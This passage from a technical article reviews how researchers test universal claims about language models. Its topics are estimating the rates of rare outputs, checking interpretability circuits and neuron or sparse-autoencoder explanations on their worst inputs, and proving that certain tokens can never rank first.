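To find out which methods work, researchers need to test them on failures whose true rates they know. Wu and Hilton (2024) created such a test in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small models with one, two and four layers, all transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The inputs were random token sequences of eight kinds, such as Python code, English words and hexadecimal digits.

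For each model and kind of input, they chose up to 256 tokens that the model rarely ranked first. For each of these tokens, the claim "this token never has rank 1" is false, but it fails on only between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They measured the true rates on about 4.3 billion inputs, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000. Plain sampling of that many inputs would usually find no failures.

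They compared four methods:

- **Token-by-token importance sampling** looks at each place in the input separately and favours tokens that tend to raise the target token's logit.
- **Random-walk importance sampling** changes one token at a time and favours whole inputs that give the target a high logit, so it can take account of combinations of tokens.
- **Activation recombination** (Quadratic Logit Decomposition) splits the model's final internal activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 inputs then give 4.3 billion artificial activations, but the method assumes that the two parts are independent.
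- **Normal margin fit** (Gaussian Logit Difference) fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then estimates how often the target comes first.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) later applied random walks to complete texts written by a model, instead of to its inputs.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura-Saito loss. If R is the true probability divided by the estimate, then:

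loss = R − ln R − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so it penalizes underestimates more. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input. The constant guess uses the same well-chosen number for every token and represents plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
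| Normal margin fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Activation recombination | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling did better than both kinds of extrapolation. The random walk worked best for the two larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Fitting a normal distribution to the margin was hardly better than guessing, so extrapolating the margins of "c" in the same way may also be unreliable.

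However, the scoring helped the methods that often found nothing. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula that replaced zeros with a small positive number. They chose the formula's settings using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester wouldn't normally know.

### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They also added a method called multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare failure through a series of more common steps. If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising levels of the target token's margin, ending at zero, then:

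P(margin ≥ 0) = P(margin ≥ L₁) × P(margin ≥ L₂, given margin ≥ L₁) × …

Their version works on the model's final internal activations:

1. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and calculate the target's margin for each.
2. Set a level that about 40% of them reach.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
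5. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the share of survivors at every level.

With 40% surviving each time, 23 levels are enough to reach a probability of 0.4^23, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

To compare methods that sometimes return zero, Parulekar and Liu devised a new scoring rule. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is:

q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

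The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, it penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2, it penalizes underestimates more, and without ε it equals the Itakura-Saito loss. The factor in front gives errors of the same proportion about equal weight for rare and very rare tokens.

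| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Activation recombination | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

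The importance sampling methods dropped from best to worst because they often found no failures and returned zero. At α = 2, an estimate of zero for a token with a true probability of one in ten million receives a penalty of about 300,000. But a tester who gets a zero knows that the search found nothing and needn't report zero as the failure rate, so these scores exaggerate the practical harm.

Multilevel splitting had the lowest loss at α = 1.5, although activation recombination almost tied with it on the two-layer model. At α = 2, activation recombination had the lowest loss because its estimates tended to be too high. A tester who worries most about missing a danger might therefore prefer activation recombination, even though its estimates are less accurate.

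Multilevel splitting's lead was clearest for the rarest tokens, whose true rates are also the least certain. A failure with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the standard error of its estimated rate is about 48% of the rate. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 occurrences, multilevel splitting no longer consistently performed best at α = 1.5. It also took 300 to 400 times as long as activation recombination.

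The random steps in multilevel splitting follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so a poor fit leads to poor estimates. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, a normal distribution gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of them. The distribution the researchers used in their main tests, which makes extreme values more likely, did so for only one.

All these results come from models with at most four layers, random inputs and a single output token. They don't show which method would work best on ordinary text with a large modern model.

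### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

A deliberate search can refute a universal claim, but its results alone don't give a failure rate. Suppose a program repeatedly edits texts to lower the margin of "c" and finds a failure in 50 of 100 attempts. That 50% is the program's success rate, not the property's failure rate.

To estimate a failure rate from search results, the tester needs to know how likely the search and ordinary sampling each were to pick each position. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for bad behaviour can become importance sampling if the tester can calculate the ratio of these two probabilities. Most searches don't record enough to do this. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

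Testers can also estimate a failure rate without finding a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

To refute a universal claim, a tester with such an estimate still needs an actual text where the property fails. An extrapolated failure rate above zero may come from the shape of the fitted curve, and multilevel splitting may find a failure at an activation that no real text produces.

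### A test plan for the letter "c"

The precise version of the claim in the first section covers a named collection of web pages, and every word beginning there that has at most 1,000 tokens before it. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. **List the positions.** Find every eligible word beginning in the collection, which doesn't require the model. Suppose there are 10 million. Label each with features that are cheap to compute, such as the language, the previous word, and whether the text is prose, a list or code.
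2. **Run a pilot.** Draw 1,000 positions uniformly from the list. At each, record the rank of "c", its margin and the entropy.
3. **Choose the strata.** Find the features that go with the smallest margins, and use them to divide the list into a weak stratum and the rest. Count the positions in each to get the weights.
4. **Draw the main sample.** Draw 3,000 new positions at random from each stratum and check the rank of "c".
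5. **Check the rest of each page.** Running the model on a page also gives its predictions at every earlier word beginning. Check these for counterexamples, but leave them out of the failure rate because they weren't drawn independently.
6. **Search near the smallest margins.** Look at the 100 positions with the smallest margins, then search the collection for similar ones. Use any failures to refute the claim, but not to estimate the rate.

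The weak stratum may consist of positions where the model gives nearly all the probability to one word, such as "States" after "United", rather than positions with flat distributions. Where many different words could come next, "c" may rank high because it stands in for every word that begins with it. Tables of numbers and passages in Russian are also worth checking, since they contain few words that begin with the Latin letter "c".

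The checks in step 5 take almost no compute. If each page has 300 earlier word beginnings, the 6,000 runs in the main sample cover up to 1.8 million more positions. The margins can help the tester decide whether to continue. If the smallest margins are close to zero and the pattern suggests a failure rate of one in a million, about ten failures may remain among the 10 million positions, and a wider search is worthwhile.

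The tester estimates the failure rate from the main sample only. For example, if the weak stratum has 5% of the positions and six of its 3,000 draws fail, while the other stratum has no failures, the estimated rate is 0.05 × 6/3,000, or 0.01%, which is about 1,000 positions in the collection.

If none of the 6,000 draws is a counterexample, the tester can calculate a 97.5% upper confidence bound on the failure rate in each stratum, so that both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. Each bound is 0.12%. The bound for the whole collection is therefore also 0.12%, so up to about 12,000 of the 10 million positions could still be counterexamples.

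## Interpretability claims tested on their worst inputs

Claims about how a model works inside can also be universal. Interpretability researchers may say that a circuit, a small part of the network, reproduces the whole model's predictions on some task, or that a neuron, a single unit of the network, is active on all instances of a concept and on nothing else. They usually test circuits by averaging over many inputs and test explanations of neurons on the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, but both tests can miss failures.

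### Circuits and resample ablation

In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. Two of the circuits are in GPT-2 small. One is for indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads a text such as "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" and should predict "Tiffany". The other is for the greater-than task, in which the model reads a text such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" and should predict a two-digit number above 94. The third circuit is in a four-layer model that completes docstrings, which are descriptions of functions in Python code. This model should predict the name of the next parameter to be described.

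To find out what a circuit can do alone, researchers have to disable the rest of the network. Setting the other signals to zero could put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Resample ablation replaces them with signals from another input instead:

1. Run the full model on a clean input, such as the sentence about Tiffany and Sean, and record its next-token distribution.
2. Run the full model on a corrupted input, which follows the same template with different details, and record the signals between its components.
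3. Run the model on the clean input again, but replace every signal outside the circuit with the one from the corrupted input.
4. Calculate the KL divergence from the full model's distribution in step 1 to the distribution in step 3.

If the circuit contains everything the model needs for the task, the replacements should make little difference.

Earlier tests of these circuits used closely matched clean and corrupted inputs. The IOI sentences had the same object and place, the docstrings differed only in their parameter names, and the greater-than sentences had the same event and century. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead paired any clean input with any corrupted one, for a million pairs per task. They then repeated the test on a million pairs matched in the original way.

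| Task | Pairing | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

When the model is nearly certain of one token, the divergence is about −ln q, where q is the circuit's probability for that token. A divergence of 0.59 then means that the circuit gives the token a probability of about 55%, and 8.83 means about 0.015%. With the original pairing, the IOI circuit therefore looks tolerable on average but fails almost completely on its worst input, where the divergence is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

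### Is free pairing a fair test?

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing on the grounds that the published explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't mention objects or places. According to that explanation, some components find names, others detect repeated names, and others suppress them. Changing the object in the corrupted sentence removes nothing that the task requires, and the sentence still follows the template.

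This is a good argument against the claim that nothing outside the circuit affects the prediction, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that the circuit chooses between the two names. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it also rises when the circuit gives the wrong probability to words such as "the" and "them". In eight of the ten worst free pairs, the circuit gave the highest probability to "them", which would naturally end the corrupted sentences, where a third person gives something to the first two.

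The narrower claim fails too. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list ten of the worst IOI pairs with the original pairing. In all ten, the full model predicted the correct name, while the circuit predicted the giver's. For example, after a sentence in which Jacob gives a necklace, the model predicted "Stephen" and the circuit predicted "Jacob".

### Patterns among the worst inputs

The ten worst free pairs are only weak evidence that romantic objects cause trouble for the IOI circuit. Six of the pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and the other four a basketball. But four of the ten used the same clean sentence, about Justin giving Erica a kiss, and two others shared a sentence about a basketball. That leaves six different clean sentences. Three of those six have a romantic object, compared with three of the eight possible objects (a ring, a kiss and a necklace).

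Two further results support the pattern. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the free pairs by object, kisses and necklaces had particularly high divergences at the extreme percentiles, although some other objects also did badly. With the original pairing, eight of the ten listed failures involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring, and each of the ten had a different clean sentence. Components outside the circuit that become active only in romantic contexts could explain this, but the researchers did not identify any.

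In the docstring task, the corrupted input mattered more. Seven of the ten worst free pairs had the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", although the clean input had no such parameter. Some signal from outside the circuit was evidently strong enough to override the correct answer.

### High divergence with the right answer

The greater-than circuit's worst free pairs had a simpler cause. They combined a late year in the clean input, such as 1694, with a corrupted input ending in 01. After 94, only five two-digit numbers are allowed, but after 01 there are 98. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the five and the circuit spreads its probability evenly over the 98, the divergence is:

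ln(98/5) = 2.98

For a clean year ending in 50, which allows 49 numbers, the divergence would be only ln(98/49), or 0.69. Late years therefore produce the highest divergences even if the circuit still favours a correct number. In all ten of the worst pairs, the circuit and the model had the same top prediction.

This explains which inputs were worst, but not why the divergence reached 5.31. Even if the model were certain of one number and the circuit spread its probability evenly over all 98, the divergence would be only ln 98, or 4.58.

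Some other large divergences for free pairs are also hard to reconcile with the logits listed beside them. In one IOI pair with a reported divergence of 13.50, the model and the circuit both rank "Allison" first. The top token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 must have a probability of at least 1/50,000, so "Allison" can add at most ln 50,000, or about 10.8, to the divergence. The model gives the other tokens too little probability for them to plausibly add the rest. The logits and divergences may come from different calculations. The examples with the original pairing don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence that the IOI and docstring circuits fail.

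The circuit's top choice can also differ from the model's when the divergence is low. With the original pairing, the greater-than circuit's divergence never exceeded 0.60, but in six of the ten listed pairs the model's top choice was 30 and the circuit's was 21. Both are correct after 1520. The circuit would therefore pass a test that accepts any correct top choice, but fail one that requires it to always match the model's.

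### Newer tests of circuits

Other researchers have also found wide variation behind a circuit's average. They often measure faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is usually the logit gap between the correct answer and a wrong one, and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model, but scores can be above 1 or below 0, so two inputs scoring 1.8 and 0.2 average to 1. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the IOI circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

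Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They made 32 versions of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentences, and used three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Of 136 pairs of versions, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did.

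One task asked which object was in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Each score is an average over the test prompts for that kind of question, so scores on the worst prompts may be lower still.

A good average can come from two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found one circuit for addition and another for the box task, and each did badly on the other's task, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. But a single circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Most of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits.

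They tried to fix this by grouping prompts according to which connections mattered most, then finding a circuit for each group. In the seven cases where neither circuit had worked on the other version, the method put the two versions in different groups. Its circuits clearly divided the versions between them in four of those seven cases, compared with two cases for random grouping. In the other 129 cases, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

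Different circuits can share the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models on a task that involves copying earlier text, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but those found on rare tokens mostly worked on common tokens, and vice versa.

Many researchers test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including connections that the circuit leaves out. In the same work, this more lenient test raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's selected connections.

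Failure on one input refutes the claim that a circuit always gives the same output as the model, but it doesn't show how much of the model's method the circuit has captured. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a very incomplete circuit may match the model on one input by coincidence. Adding more of the right connections can then worsen the match on that input while making the circuit more like the model overall.

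The newer tests are more demanding, but they don't yet show that newer circuits for language models match the model on their worst inputs. The strongest results are in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), which proves that circuits agree with a model throughout a region of inputs, but only for small image models.

### Neurons that fire on "all and only" a concept

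An explanation of a neuron implies two universal claims. If a neuron represents days of the week, it should fire on all of them and on nothing else. In 2023, researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activity, then correlating the predictions with the real activity.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 explanations at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They tested the two directions separately:

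- For "all", they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron fired.
- For "only", they searched a large body of text for words that made the neuron fire. GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the explanation.

A manual check found that over 95% of the test sentences were valid, and the researchers excluded the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

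On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that matched their explanations, and only 50% of the words that made them fire matched those explanations. The neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 explanations, higher GPT-4 scores were not associated with better results (the correlation was −0.1).

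The GPT-4 score could miss these failures because it used only ten pieces of text for each neuron, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about half of its instances, but "2001" can't be among the five strongest examples. If it occurs in one text in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is:

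1 − 0.999^5 = 0.005

The explanation would therefore usually get a perfect score. Sampling test sentences directly from the concept reveals the failure immediately, because about half of them contain "2001".

Vague wording makes some explanations hard to refute. One is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark is an exception. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". A tester has to decide what such an explanation covers before counting failures.

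Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses neurons the way their explanations suggest. For a neuron that represents years, they could run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but set the neuron to the value it has for the year 2000. If the model relies on that neuron for the year, it should answer 2001. On most tasks, replacing the values of neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as replacing the values of random neurons, so even an explanation that correctly predicts when a neuron fires can be wrong about what the neuron does.

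### Why "starts with S" fails on "short"

Instead of individual neurons, many researchers now study features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time. Each pattern has its own unit, called a latent, that switches it on. Researchers hope each latent corresponds to one concept.

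In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter. Counterexamples are convenient to find for this concept because anyone can check the correct answer for every word. They mainly used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter directly from the model's activations.

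One latent appeared to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words it fired on with the share of its firings that were on S-words, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't fire on "short", even though the probe detected the first letter and the model could spell the word. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead.

This second latent carried the missing information. It contained the direction for "starts with S" at about a fifth of the main latent's strength, but it fired about five times as strongly, so the two made similar total contributions. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

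Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption and traced it to autoencoder training, which penalizes the total activity of the latents. The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder can build "starts with S" into the latent for "short" and leave the main S latent off. One active latent then represents both facts, which lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy.

They proved this for a simple case with two perpendicular directions of equal length. Let p₁ be the share of inputs with only the general feature and p₂ the share with both features. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The average activity is then:

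p₁ + p₂(2 − δ)

In one simulation, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one, so p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.05. With complete absorption, the autoencoder can rebuild every input perfectly while its average activity falls from 0.30 to 0.25. It learned this solution. When the features occurred independently, it learned one latent for each, as intended.

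The failure on "short" led to the prediction that a latent for a broad concept is likely to fail where a more specific latent covers the same input. For example, a latent for "mathematics" might miss texts about algebra. These failures are systematic, and a larger training set wouldn't necessarily remove them.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but the main latents missed. They counted a case only if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and pointed partly in the direction of the letter:

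absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classified correctly

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in autoencoders with more latents or with fewer latents active at once. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent fires weakly. The method, which switches latents off, also can't detect absorption in the last layers of Gemma-2-2B, where the information about the first letter has already moved to another position. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, avoids this last limit by measuring how much the latents contribute to the letter's direction instead.

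### Testing more than the strongest examples

A feature's strongest examples can't show which cases it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. They then measured the feature's sensitivity, the share of new texts that activated it.

Of 1,347 features in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the new texts were suitable, people compared them with the original examples without knowing the source of either. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

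Most features scored well, but ten texts are a small sample. Even if a feature fires on all ten, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 26%. Tian and colleagues also excluded rare features and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from the autoencoder, so the results are weak evidence about the rest.

The choice of score also matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires on pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. A score based only on the pictures that make it fire could rate "animal" a perfect explanation, and a score based only on pictures of dogs could do the same for "dog". Comparing the pictures that fit the explanation with all those that make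 the neuron fire singles out "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by removing half of the correct labels for a concept or adding wrong ones. A useful score should get worse in both cases, but only five reliably did. The methods that failed included mixing the strongest examples with random ones, as in the GPT-4 scores for GPT-2 XL. The five that passed are still summaries, so a high score doesn't rule out exceptions. A latent that misses one S-word in a thousand and makes no other mistakes has an F1 score of 0.9995.

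*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a broader sample. For each feature, it takes examples from all four quarters of the range of nonzero activity, random texts where the feature is inactive, and inactive examples where a similar feature fires. The last group is harder to tell apart from the active examples, so it better tests whether an explanation is too broad.

These methods are better at finding failures, but the features have not clearly become more reliable. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew larger, across seven designs. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from first letters to families of concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so researchers can count every miss and false alarm without relying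 on a probe or a written explanation.

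## When proof or exhaustive checking settles a claim

A tester can sometimes settle a universal claim, either by checking every case in a small domain or by proving the claim from the model's structure. Researchers have tried this with the claims that every token in a language model's vocabulary can be the top prediction and that different prompts always give different internal states. The proofs cover far more inputs than anyone could test, but they depend on assumptions about real models that testers can often check only by sampling.

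### A token that can never come first

At each position, the network converts the text so far into a hidden state h, which is a list of d numbers. The output layer has an output vector w(v) for every token v, also with d numbers, and some models add a constant b(v), called a bias. The logit of v is:

z(v) = w(v) · h + b(v)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Consider a model with two-number hidden states, no biases and four tokens:

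| Token | Output vector | Logit at h = (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | x |
| B | (−1, 1) | −x + y |
| C | (−1, −1) | −x − y |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 |

D's vector is a weighted average of the other three:

½(1, 0) + ¼(−1, 1) + ¼(−1, −1) = (0, 0)

D's logit is therefore the same weighted average of the other three logits for every hidden state. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so D's logit is never strictly the largest. At most, it ties with the other three, at h = (0, 0).

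On a graph, D's vector lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. In a model without biases, a token can't get the highest score if its vector is inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) calls such a token unargmaxable, after argmax, the operation that picks the largest value.

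An unargmaxable token can still appear in the output if the program samples from the full distribution instead of always taking the top token. At h = (0.35, 0), for example, D ranks second with a probability of 26%, behind A with 37%, so sampling would often pick it.

Without biases, doubling the hidden state h doubles every logit and leaves the ranks unchanged. With biases, the size of h can change the ranks. If D has a bias of 1 and the others have none, D comes first everywhere inside the triangle with corners (1, 2), (1, −2) and (−1, 0), and nowhere outside it. D therefore can't come first if the network produces only large hidden states.

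The same limits rule out many complete rankings. Four tokens can be ranked in 24 ways, but a model whose hidden states have two numbers and whose output layer has no biases can produce only 12 of them. For ten tokens, it can produce 90 out of 3,628,800. Training affects which rankings are possible, but not how many. All rankings are possible only when d, the size of the hidden state, is at least the number of tokens minus one. In GPT-2 small, d is 768 and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

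### A fast search and an exact test

Grivas and colleagues combined two methods to find out whether a token t can come first. They began with a fast search:

1. Start with the hidden state h = w(t), which usually gives t a high logit.
2. Find the token i with the highest logit. If it is t, stop: h is a witness, an example that proves t can come first.
3. Otherwise, move h to its mirror image across the boundary where t and i have equal logits. Now t beats i by as much as it lost before.
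4. Return to step 2, up to 2,500 times.

In the four-token model, the search succeeds immediately for A, B and C, because each has the highest logit at its own output vector. For D, the search starts at (0, 0), where all four tokens tie, and never moves. It finds no witness for D, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

The exact test is a linear program, a calculation that finds the largest possible value of a quantity subject to linear inequalities. The quantity here is r, the radius of a ball of hidden states in which t always comes first. For every other token i, the center h of the ball must satisfy:

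(w(i) − w(t)) · h + r‖w(i) − w(t)‖ ≤ b(t) − b(i)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Grivas and colleagues also required every number in h to be between −100 and 100. If the program finds a solution with r above zero, h is a witness. If there is no such solution, no hidden state within those limits puts t first.

For D, the inequalities are:

x + r ≤ 0

−x + y + √2 r ≤ 0

−x − y + √2 r ≤ 0

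Adding twice the first inequality to the other two cancels x and y, leaving (2 + 2√2)r ≤ 0. So r can't be positive, which rules out infinitely many hidden states at once.

The linear program was too slow to run on every token, so Grivas and colleagues used it only where the search had failed or had found a witness outside the limits. The whole scan took three days on a 12-core processor.

### What the scan found

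| Models | Number tested | Number with unargmaxable tokens | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 7 | 0 | |
| Helsinki translation models | 32 | 13 | Yes |
| FAIR translation models | 4 | 0 | No |
| Edinburgh translation models | 82 | 0 | Yes |
| Bergamot translation models | 25 | 0 | Yes |

The seven language models were GPT-2 and two versions each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. Only GPT-2 writes text from left to right; the others fill in gaps. The fast search found a witness for every token in all seven models, in fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average.

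Of the 143 translation models, 13 had unargmaxable tokens. Most of these tokens were single characters or garbled strings. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and most of the Russian word for "preliminary", and both were rare because the tokenizer usually split those words differently. Grivas and colleagues concluded that the unargmaxable tokens were unlikely to affect translation quality.

A failed search turned out to be poor evidence that no witness exists. Three Edinburgh models for translating Chinese into English differed only in their random starting parameters, but the search failed on 8 tokens in one, 3 in another and 366 in the third. The linear program found a witness for every one of these tokens.

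The positive findings depend heavily on the limit of ±100. For the Arabic–English model, the search failed on 40 tokens, but the linear program classified 184 as unargmaxable. The search probably found witnesses for at least 144 of those 184 tokens, but only outside the limit. Such a token could come first if the network produced large enough hidden states.

To check the limit, Grivas and colleagues ran two of the 13 models on 10 million sentence pairs each. The numbers in the hidden states ranged from −57.5 to 58.9 in the Bulgarian–English model and from −95.4 to 94.4 in the English–Russian one, so the limit held, but only narrowly in the second model. The algebra is certain, but its conclusion about real translations depends on no hidden state ever exceeding the limit, which is itself a universal claim, supported here only by a sample. In a model without biases the limit makes no difference,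 because shrinking a witness towards zero keeps the same token first.

### When the program finds a witness

If the linear program has no solution, no text of any length can put the token first, provided the hidden states stay within the limits. The proof doesn't depend on what the earlier layers do. A solution proves much less, because it is a hidden state that would put the token first but that the network may never produce from a real prompt.

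One reason is that the network's hidden states are bounded. *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)*, a forum post, explains that the final hidden state is the sum of the starting embedding and one update from each block of the network. Each block rescales its input before using it, which limits the size of its update and therefore of the sum. A witness outside the region defined by these limits is unreachable, but one inside it may be unreachable too, because the region also contains states that no prompt produces.

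Training may also make some states hard to reach. Grivas and colleagues suspect that if the hidden states that favor a token are hard to find with a search algorithm, they will also be hard for the network to learn to produce through gradient descent. They left this for future work.

To prove that a token can be the top prediction, a tester therefore needs a prompt for which the model ranks it first. The tester can start by asking the model to repeat the token. Each success proves the claim for one token, so finding a successful prompt for every token in the vocabulary proves the whole claim by exhaustive checking. If the tester finds no such prompt for a token, that token remains undecided unless the linear program rules it out.

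The 2022 scan appears to be the latest exact one, and it covered seven older language models, so its result doesn't settle the question for current ones. Anyone can run the same test on an open model, since its output vectors are public. For closed models, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) showed that the outputs can be enough to run the test. A model's logits all lie in a space with about d dimensions, and a user who collects enough of them can reconstruct that space and look for tokens that never come first anywhere in it.

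### How accurate can the top probabilities be?

An output layer that can't produce every ranking can't produce every distribution either. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved the limit on distributions using a table of the true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. The table's matrix rank (unrelated to a token's rank) is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built as weighted sums. If the model's hidden dimension d is less than the matrix rank minus one, the model gives the wrong distribution in at least one context, whatever its parameters.

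This refutes the claim that such a model matches the true distribution at every position, but it doesn't show at which position the match fails, how large the error is, or whether the error affects likely tokens or only those at rank 30,000.

Chang and McCallum argued in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (2022) that likely tokens can get too little probability, because a single hidden state can't be close to the vectors of all the likely next tokens if the vectors of other tokens lie between them. Suppose one token's vector is exactly halfway between those of two others, and there are no biases. Whenever the outer two have equal logits, the middle one has the same logit. All three tokens then have the same probability, which can be at most a third, so the model can never give the outer two 50% each.

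That example depends on where the vectors are. *Lost in Backpropagation* proves that even with d = 2, some output layer can give the top token its correct probability to any desired precision, for a vocabulary of any size. One such layer has its output vectors at different points on a circle centred on zero. A hidden state that points towards one of them gives that vector's token the highest probability. Lengthening the hidden state raises this probability smoothly from an equal share towards 100%, so it passes through every value in between.

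The four-token model also has d = 2, yet D can never come first. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about the best possible output layer, while the linear program tests one particular layer.

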